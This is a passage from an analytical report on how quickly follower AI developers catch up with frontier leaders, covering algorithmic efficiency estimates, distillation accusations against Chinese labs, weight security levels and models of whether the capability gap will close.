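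Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares all of these estimates and settles on about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It gives two reasons to doubt that researchers find new algorithms this quickly. First, DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so tenfold yearly growth would make its methods almost a million times more efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Second, much of the gain probably came from better training data.

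The other reason is that some methods help more at larger scale. In experiments, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Part of the measured growth in efficiency may therefore come from using a few old ideas with more compute. A follower with little compute would gain less from such ideas, so its g would be lower than the leader's. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough compute to use them. The Transformer experiments used far less compute than real training runs, so it is uncertain how much this matters for today's followers.

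More recent work has not settled on a figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still finds a tenfold disagreement between sources in October 2026.

### Compute, shared progress and company secrets

The lag formula assumes that leader and follower have equally good methods at any given time. If the leader's private methods double its efficiency, the follower needs twice as much compute to match it, which adds 4.6 months to the wait when g = 6. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure such advantages in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*

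The study covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight, and uses their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. It calculates each model's training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A regression then splits the differences in scores into four parts: compute, the period of release (for progress shared by everyone), the company, and a remainder specific to each model. In the regression, ten times the compute slightly more than doubles the odds of a correct answer.

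Mertens and colleagues compared the importance of these factors using a Shapley decomposition, which averages how much each factor adds to the explanation over every order in which the factors could be added. Across all models, compute explains 32% of the differences in scores, and 47% remains specific to individual models. Company methods explain 14 to 18%, which is most of the remaining fifth, and shared progress explains the rest. Among the major developers, compute explains 45%. When the regression covers only these developers' larger models or only their smaller ones, company methods explain as much as 34%.

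Compute matters even more for the best models. The top score rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while the compute behind it grew about 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance to compute and 88% of GPT-4.5's. The 5,000-fold increase is doubtful because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, and the study relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a later model. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without any estimates from this source, and compute remained the main driver.

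Methods made more difference to smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold during the period, with company methods and shared progress contributing about equally. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times. Company methods here include better data and the use of a larger model as a teacher, as well as secret algorithms.

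For shared progress alone, the study finds that reaching a given score took 7.5 times as much compute in the first of its three periods as in the last. The midpoints of those two periods are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed fell by an average of roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the traditional estimate. But in the regression, all of the improvement came between the first and second periods and none between the second and third, so it is weak evidence for a steady rate. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which now hold the top scores.

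These results suggest that a follower without much compute can use clever methods to reach a level the leaders have already passed, but can't expect to take the lead that way.

### The price of using a capability

A smaller model that matches an older one's capability is also cheaper to use, because each token takes fewer operations. Gundlach and colleagues, whose estimates Tadepalli draws on, find that better hardware lowers the price of a fixed benchmark score about 1.3-fold a year and better algorithms lower it about threefold, for a combined drop of almost fourfold. Competition can lower the price further by reducing sellers' profit margins.

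This trend applies to a fixed level of capability, while the newest models can stay expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 costs about thirteen times as much per output token as Amazon's less capable Ergo.

Price per token is a poor guide to what a customer pays for a finished piece of work, since models differ in how much they write and how often they succeed. If the customer can recognise a failure and simply try again, the average cost is

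cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens, writes 100,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time, so a finished task costs $2 on average. Its successor costs $4 per million tokens but reasons at greater length, writing 600,000 tokens per attempt, and succeeds 80% of the time. A finished task now costs $3, although the price per token has fallen by 60%. The new model could still be the better choice if someone has to check every attempt, because it fails less often.

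The price per token can also rise while the cost of a task falls, if a better model needs fewer tokens or fewer attempts. On Artificial Analysis' tests, Fable 5.2 used nearly four times as many tokens as the median model, which could therefore charge nearly four times as much per token and cost the same overall. A follower that charges a tenth of the leader's price per token may therefore offer a much smaller saving per task, or none on tasks that it usually fails.

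### Testing the formula on GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which had a similar ECI score, on 27 January 2026, 173 days later. Epoch AI gives these figures:

| Model | Training compute | Epoch AI's confidence | ECI score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Speculative | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Likely | 148.2 | 145.1 to 154.6 |

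Kimi K2.5 took about 11.4 times less compute. If efficiency gains explained the whole difference, efficiency would have had to grow by 11.4^(365 / 173), or about 170-fold, a year. That is nearly three times MIRI's highest figure and 17 times Epoch AI's best guess. At Epoch AI's tenfold rate, Moonshot would have needed almost 13 months instead of under six.

The compute figures may be wrong. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used for GPT-5, and a modest error would change the result greatly because annualizing a half-year ratio roughly squares it. If GPT-5 had really used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 40% less than Epoch AI's figure, the implied growth would drop from 170-fold to about 60-fold. For the growth to be only tenfold, the true figure would have to be almost four times lower than the estimate.

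The two models' scores also differ slightly. Their ranges overlap, so Kimi K2.5 might be as good as GPT-5, but its best estimate is 1.8 points lower. Converted to the ECI scale, Ho and colleagues' k implies that a tenfold increase in compute is worth roughly nine points. Moonshot would then have needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach GPT-5's score with the same methods. Allowing for this also lowers the implied growth to about 60-fold, even with Epoch AI's compute figures unchanged.

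Differences between companies can have the same effect without any progress over time. Mertens and colleagues found that even after they accounted for company and release period, a model near the top of the efficiency ranking used compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. An 11.4-fold difference between two models is well within that range. In another pair from Epoch AI's table, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score 93 days later with an eighth of the compute, which implies that efficiency grows about 4,000-fold a year. Comparisons over such short intervals mostly reflect differences between companies.

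Comparing two models from the same company removes much of this difference. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 4.3 points higher than its earlier R1 with almost the same compute. By the same rough conversion, DeepSeek's efficiency grew about eightfold a year, close to Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold. The formula therefore seems more useful for estimating average trends than for predicting when a particular company will catch up with another.

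Copying could also explain part of the result. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the compute spent on the stronger model doesn't appear in the follower's total. If Moonshot distilled the leaders' models, some of Kimi K2.5's apparent efficiency came from other companies' earlier work. The same could be true of DeepSeek's eightfold improvement, so comparing models from the same company doesn't rule out copying.

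## How do followers copy what the leaders have built?

A follower can train its model on the output of a stronger one, rebuild a method that a leader has described or merely shown to work, hire people who know the method, buy training material from the leader's suppliers, or steal the model. The follower needs chips in every case, even to run a stolen model.

### Training on a stronger model's output

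The stronger model in distillation is called the "teacher", and the model that learns from it is the "student". Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the technique in 2015. In their version, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to all the possible answers. If a language model acting as teacher gives the next token v a probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training reduces

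Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v))

summed over all tokens. The sum reaches zero when the two models agree.

A developer can do this with its own models, or with open-weight models if the licence permits it. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry brief, calls both authorised distillation. Customers of a closed model normally see only the text it writes, so a follower has to train the student to make that text more probable. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that "synthetic data" would be a better name for this.

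The simplest training examples pair questions with the teacher's answers. They work well for style and format but poorly for hard problems. A student trained on the answer to one mathematics problem, such as 204, learns almost nothing about how to solve the next. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, is much more useful because it shows how the teacher divided up the problem, checked its steps and abandoned approaches that failed.

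The teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. This lets the student learn from its own mistakes, even in fields such as legal writing, where no simple program can check an answer.

Because reasoning traces are so useful, leaders hide them. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning and cited competitive advantage as one reason. Claude now summarises its reasoning too, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

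### What distillation adds in experiments

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 compares two ways of training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one copy on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and it solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. Another copy, trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher model, solved 47.0%.

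Far fewer examples can be enough. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Qwen model of the same size on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. They put most of their effort into choosing the questions, and training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. The model's AIME score rose from 27% to 57%, partly because the surrounding software made it reason for longer, and its score on a difficult science test rose from 49% to 60%. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the traces probably taught the model to make better use of what it had already learned.

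Distillation works less well when the student is very small. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), Li and colleagues found that models with up to three billion weights often learned more from short traces or weaker teachers than from the long traces of strong ones. The best model isn't always the best teacher for larger students either. The *OpenThoughts* project (2025) got better results with Alibaba's QwQ-32B as teacher than with DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher. A follower may therefore not need a closed model. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to replace closed models as teachers.

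All of these students were far below the frontier, and it is unclear how much a large model gains from a teacher only slightly better than itself. Anthropic reports that its own research found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than Chinese developers had collected, but it gives no figures. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says that a leader's traces are an excellent starting point for training a model to reason, but are not the main driver of Chinese progress.

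### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI opened an investigation with Microsoft soon after DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025. In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of hiding where its requests came from, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. At about the same time, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning traces.

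In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly got access through resellers. Anthropic extended the accusation to seven companies in its September report.

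| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu AI | not accused | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
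| SenseTime | not accused | no count |

Anthropic had given a much lower figure for Alibaba in a June letter to US lawmakers, 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). The two counts are compatible, because together they would require an average of at least 2.2 million exchanges a day for the rest of June and July, which is below the daily peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports.

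These numbers are a better measure of how heavily a company used Claude than of how much its models learned. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up traces it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training software. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, displayed the replies as Kimi's and kept at least some of them for training. A single programming task can also take dozens of exchanges. Still, *s1* needed only 1,000 examples, so even the smallest count in the table could have been enough to improve a model.

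On 30 September 2026, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users but attributed only a core group's activity to people linked to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

The US government supports the companies. In April, the White House warned of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese developers. The agencies wrote that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these developers' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop.

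Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies link a campaign against Claude 3.7, GPT-5, Grok 4 and other models to the training of DeepSeek's V3 and R1. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before almost all of the models on the list. Only the versions of GPT-4 could have contributed to the original V3 and R1, though the other models could have contributed to DeepSeek's later updates. The agencies also claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot unveiled K3 in July, so Fable's output could have been used only in the last weeks of training.

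China's government called the claims "unfounded accusations" and said distillation was common throughout the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek wrote that it had not deliberately added synthetic data to the pre-training of V3, the model R1 is built on, but that the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. American developers learn from Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines Lab generated some early training data for its Inkling model with Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public.

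Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and request data that matched the profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, but neither it nor OpenAI has published the logs. Similar wording in two models' answers proves little, because both may have learned from the same web pages. The accusers also have an interest in the matter, since they compete with these companies and Anthropic campaigns for tighter limits on chip exports. The accused probably did use American models on a large scale, since several companies and agencies report the same pattern, but the effect on their own models is much less certain.

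### Defences against distillation

A leader can demand proof of identity, hide or summarise its models' reasoning, and look for accounts that send many similar requests. Anthropic said that its newest safeguards had cut the amount of harvested data by 90 to 99%, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. According to IBTimes UK, the distillers then turned to OpenAI. The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's output for Kimi K3.1 Pro and a new version of V4.1 Flash. Neither company has confirmed this, and no public technical evidence supports it.

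Resellers make enforcement harder. Uren describes a grey market in which students, programmers and companies in China buy access to Claude for 70 to 90% less than the official price. Some resellers can afford this because they also sell their customers' conversations to model developers. Anthropic says SenseTime trained on transcripts bought this way. Banning SenseTime's own accounts would not have stopped this, because the conversations came from ordinary users.

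In their advisory, the US agencies recommend giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. SecureWorld points out that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers too. The surest defence is to limit what customers can access. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its restricted Mythos models. Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and used the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model instead.

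### From o1 to R1

OpenAI said it used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason, and it published graphs showing that the model's accuracy rose steadily with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm, the data or the raw reasoning, but competitors now knew that the approach worked and was worth spending compute on. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview, and the finished R1 two months later. Moonshot presented a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1.

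DeepSeek's paper disclosed much more. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and gives each attempt a reward r, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each attempt was than the group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

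If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm raises or lowers the probability of each attempt's tokens according to its A. Earlier methods usually needed a second large model to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

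DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to V3 without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, but it mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1 itself, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples and alternated between supervised training and reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same test, compared with 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek's R1 paper also describes two failed approaches, and knowing about them may have saved other developers months of work. DeepSeek published the weights but not the training data or the full code.

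Other groups soon repeated parts of the work. In early 2025, researchers at Berkeley used reinforcement learning to teach a model with three billion weights to solve an arithmetic puzzle, for less than $30. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University attempted something harder in *DAPO* (2025). Their first attempt, with GRPO and Qwen2.5-32B, reached only 30% on AIME, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported for the same model. After adding several techniques of their own, they reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. They published their code and data for other groups to build on.

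These replications show that developers can produce reasoning without o1's hidden traces, but most used Qwen models, so they don't show that reasoning is easy to produce from scratch. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, and its score on a standard test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Qwen had apparently learned much of the skill before the experiment began, and its training data is not public.

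A leader can withhold its methods, as OpenAI did, but it can hardly sell a product without showing what the product does. In OpenAI's case, secrecy alone delayed followers by about four months.

### Staff and suppliers

Employees who leave a developer take knowledge that never appears in a paper, such as which experiments failed. Anthropic was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, who had led much of the work on GPT-3. Three years later, Anthropic had a model as good as GPT-4. California, where most of the leading developers are based, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor.

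Far fewer researchers seem to move from the American leaders to China. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay in the US. One exception is Yao Shunyu, who worked on agents at OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist in 2025. DeepSeek recruited mostly within China. Zegart and Johnston of the Hoover Institution (2025) traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on its papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked abroad. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, though not necessarily at an AI company. Returning staff therefore can't account for most of what DeepSeek knew, although one well-informed person may be enough to pass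 on an important idea.

Developers also share suppliers. Specialised firms write examples, grade answers and build environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise a task and receive a score. When Meta bought 49% of one such firm, Scale AI, in June 2025, Google and OpenAI moved to reduce their business with it. Reuters reported that Scale's customers feared exposing their research plans to Meta. The leaders take this risk seriously, but there is little public evidence of how much followers have learned through shared suppliers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that Chinese firms will supply such data if demand is high enough, because the business is easy to enter.

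### Chips as a limit on followers

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 processors, which Nvidia had designed with slower connections to comply with the original rules. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad.

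DeepSeek's most famous figure, the $5.6 million cost of training V3, makes chips look less important than they are. It covers 2.8 million processor hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and excludes earlier experiments and buying the hardware. The US agencies add that it also excludes the cost of data obtained through distillation. The reinforcement learning and data preparation that turned V3 into R1 cost only $294,000, but DeepSeek had to build V3 first.

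Experiments also need chips, so a shortage makes it harder to find new methods or to work out which of a leader's ideas are worth copying. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. A follower short of chips may therefore lack new ideas as well as the scale that Mertens and colleagues found so important at the frontier.

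Distillation partly gets around the chip shortage, because the leader's chips produce the traces. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 100,000 processor hours, while training *s1* on a teacher's traces took seven. The two models aren't equally good, but the difference in training time explains why a company with few chips would want to use a teacher. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, since training on millions of exchanges still takes advanced chips. That is true for a large new model, but much less so for a small one that learns from a few thousand traces.

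### Theft of weights and methods

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once and can remove its safeguards. Distillation is slower and less complete, but it doesn't require breaking into the servers that hold the weights. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that distillation bypasses the leaders' investments in protecting their weights.

RAND (2024), a research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights, each designed to stop a more capable kind of attacker.

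| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's weakest category of attacker is one person with a budget of up to $1,000, and its strongest is a state operation with about a thousand experts and up to $1 billion. For one type of attack, RAND estimated that an amateur had less than a 20% chance of success and the strongest states more than an 80% chance. It advised developers to keep fewer copies of the weights, limit who could reach them and watch for dishonest employees. None of these measures was in wide use in 2024, and Level 5 includes measures that weren't yet feasible.

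In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it. The newspaper cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the claim (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither had fully reached level 3 (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anthropic had acknowledged in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the level required (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has several layers of protection and uses AI in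 them (Newsit, *OpenAI και Anthropic*).

Better security slows research because it means cutting systems off from outside networks and giving fewer employees access. Anthropic has started to accept some of this slowdown. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its methods, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. It also delayed training its next model, in part to improve security.

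No theft of a leading closed model's weights has been publicly confirmed. In a lesser case in January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China* describes a 2025 report that includes a secondhand account of an attack on a large American company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. The report names neither the company nor the thief. There is firmer evidence that methods have been stolen. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train AI while he was secretly working with companies in China. If a state stole a model's weights, the theft might never become public, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

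### How much does each channel explain?

The US agencies consider distillation the core of Chinese developers' strategy, while Interconnected predicts that losing it would be a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies such as Moonshot more than large technology firms with their own data. Anthropic's counts seem to conflict with the second part of that prediction, because Alibaba, one of the largest of these firms, was by far the heaviest user. Alibaba may need Claude more than its size suggests, or it may just have had more money to spend on a convenient shortcut.

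The gaps between the leading American companies give a rough baseline for how quickly a developer can catch up without distillation. Amodei says these companies are often only a few months apart, and puts Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind. If the American companies don't secretly distil one another's models, published ideas, staff movement and independent research are enough for a company with plenty of chips to close a gap within months. The comparison doesn't show how much longer Chinese developers would take without distillation.

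The channels also depend on one another, so their contributions can't simply be added up. R1 needed OpenAI's demonstration, DeepSeek's own algorithm and a strong base model, and it might not have appeared in January 2025 if any one of them had been missing. Likewise, nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much of the 11-fold saving in compute calculated for Kimi K2.5 came from better methods and how much from borrowed data.

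A developer could answer this most directly by training the same large model twice, with and without a teacher's output, and publishing both results. An independent auditor could also compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's logs with a follower's training data to establish how much of the material ended up in each model, though no Chinese company has an obvious reason to agree. A less exact test may already be under way. If Anthropic's new safeguards work as well as it claims and OpenAI introduces similar ones, developers that depended on distillation should fall further behind in coding and agent tasks over their next few releases than those that didn't.

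## Will the gap close?

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) forecast an exact date for the gap between open-weight and closed models to close. The lag on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and Dborin fitted a straight line to it and extended the line to zero.

The forecast date has passed, and the gap hasn't closed. A lag of zero means that an open-weight model scores at least as high as every closed one. On the Intelligence Index, which the forecast used, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points when Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. On 3 December, Raschka also found a lag of 93 days, but he used the Progress Index, which has different tests, so his figure isn't a direct check of the forecast.

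Dborin doubted the result from the start. The same calculation for 18 of Artificial Analysis' benchmarks and indices gave an average lag of just under five months, which had stayed almost flat for the whole period. In coding, the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other tests it had grown moderately.

### Why the straight line failed

Followers' lag in coding has already fallen from 15 months to one or two, so it can't fall that far again. If coding drove much of the improvement on the overall index, that trend had to slow once followers had nearly caught up in coding, and a straight line can't show the slowdown.

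The gap has also widened again after narrowing. In Mozilla's comparison of average benchmark scores, as reported by Business Standard, closed models led by 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 and by 0.5 points that August. The gap came close to zero in February 2025, after DeepSeek-R1, but widened to 3.3 points as closed reasoning models pulled ahead again. A straight-line projection from the two 2024 figures would have put open-weight models in the lead within weeks and almost 18 points ahead by January 2026. The reversal fits the view of Cloutier and colleagues that the gap moves in cycles, widening at the start of each new era.

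On some tests, the gap had arguably closed before December. Moonshot's own results, listed by Metro Libre, show K3.1 Pro scoring 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 65.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. A forecast that the gap will close therefore needs to specify which test it means.

### The argument that cheap and expensive models converge

A better forecast would explain why the gap would shrink. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that it would shrink because each additional unit of compute improves a model less than the one before. The paper compares a leader whose spending grows every year with a "meek" developer that always has $1,000 to train a model.

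They measure performance by loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Using an established relationship between loss L and training compute C, they assume

L(C) = 1070 C^−0.155 + 1.7

No amount of compute can remove the 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. Both developers benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The meek developer's effective compute (the number of operations, adjusted for better algorithms) therefore grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader also increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold.

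If the two start level, the leader pulls ahead at first. With these numbers, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it has fallen to 0.09, even though the leader by then spends around 340,000 times as much. The gap shrinks because both models are approaching the same minimum loss, and the leader has almost no room left to improve. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes about ten years after the start.

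People who only want to use a model benefit even more. If running costs fall to a tenth, a user with a fixed budget can run a model ten times as large, which corresponds to about a hundred times the training compute. In Artificial Analysis' data, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best models at any price, which supports this part of the argument. Gundlach and colleagues call their data on training budgets inconclusive. They had to use the number of weights as a rough substitute for compute, and on that measure the gap looked constant or growing.

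In this model, the lag keeps growing even as the developers' AI models converge. After ten years, the meek developer has the effective compute that the leader had in year 5.2, so it is almost five years behind, and it falls nearly six months further behind every year. The AI models become similar only because five years of progress eventually makes very little difference to the loss. Real followers have stayed only months behind, which suggests that their effective compute, including any gains from copying, has grown about as fast as the leaders'.

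Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument holds for models that learn by reinforcement learning or from data they generate themselves. Such models do more than imitate human text, so they may not be approaching the same floor. The argument may also not hold in competition, where a tiny advantage can decide who wins.

### Why the choice of measure decides the answer

A year later, the same three researchers and two others returned to the question in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They again assume that leader and follower share improvements in hardware and algorithms while the leader's spending grows faster, and ask which measures of performance converge in the long run.

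Suppose the leader's effective compute grows b-fold a year and the follower's a-fold, with b larger than a. A measure P converges if

P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0 as t grows

Any measure with a maximum, such as a percentage score on a benchmark, passes this test because both developers eventually get close to the maximum. For a measure without a maximum, the result depends on how fast it rises with compute, C. If it rises in proportion to log C, the gap is t(log b − log a), which grows forever. If it rises in proportion to log log C, the gap settles at a constant, log(log b / log a). Among measures that grow smoothly without a maximum, the gap closes only for those that rise more slowly than log log C, which itself rises extremely slowly.

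The same ability can often be measured in two ways, and the gap may close on one measure but not the other. A cheap phone can beat the world chess champion, so the most expensive chess program no longer has an advantage in games against humans, but more computing power still wins games between programs.

For agents, the important example is the time horizon that the research organisation METR measures, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If a model makes a mistake at each step with probability ε and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with probability q is

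n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

In the table, both developers cut their errors to a tenth, and the leader always makes half as many as the follower.

| Follower's error per step | Leader's error per step | Score gap on a ten-step task | Gap in task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.7 points | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.5 points | 693 steps |

Customers with ten-step tasks would soon see no reason to pay for the leader's model, but those who want to hand over a whole project would see the leader's advantage grow tenfold. The formula is only a rough guide, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes.

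Fogelson and colleagues also apply METR's trend to a follower that was level with the leader at GPT-4 in March 2023 and has had a constant budget since. In their calculation, the leader's advantage on four-hour tasks falls from about 40 percentage points in late 2026 to 8 points in early 2033, while its advantage in time horizon grows from about seven hours to 14,000 hours. They call these results stylised estimates, not forecasts, and extending a trend that far is as open to doubt as Dborin's line.

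Two of their other points matter for the next few years. First, a gap that will eventually close usually widens before it narrows, and it may take a long time to close. Second, some rewards go only to whoever is best. If a government gives a contract to the highest-scoring model, a half-point lead is worth as much as a forty-point lead.

The effect of export controls on chips also depends on whether the measure of performance has a ceiling. With a ceiling, the controls only delay a rival, but without one, they can maintain a gap for as long as they limit the rival's compute.

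### Forces that widen the gap

Unequal compute is the best documented of these forces, but it widens the gap slowly. Suppose efficiency improves sixfold a year, the leader's compute grows fourfold and the follower's grows threefold. By the formula used earlier for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, the lag grows by about one month a year. If the follower's compute doesn't grow at all, the lag grows by about five months a year.

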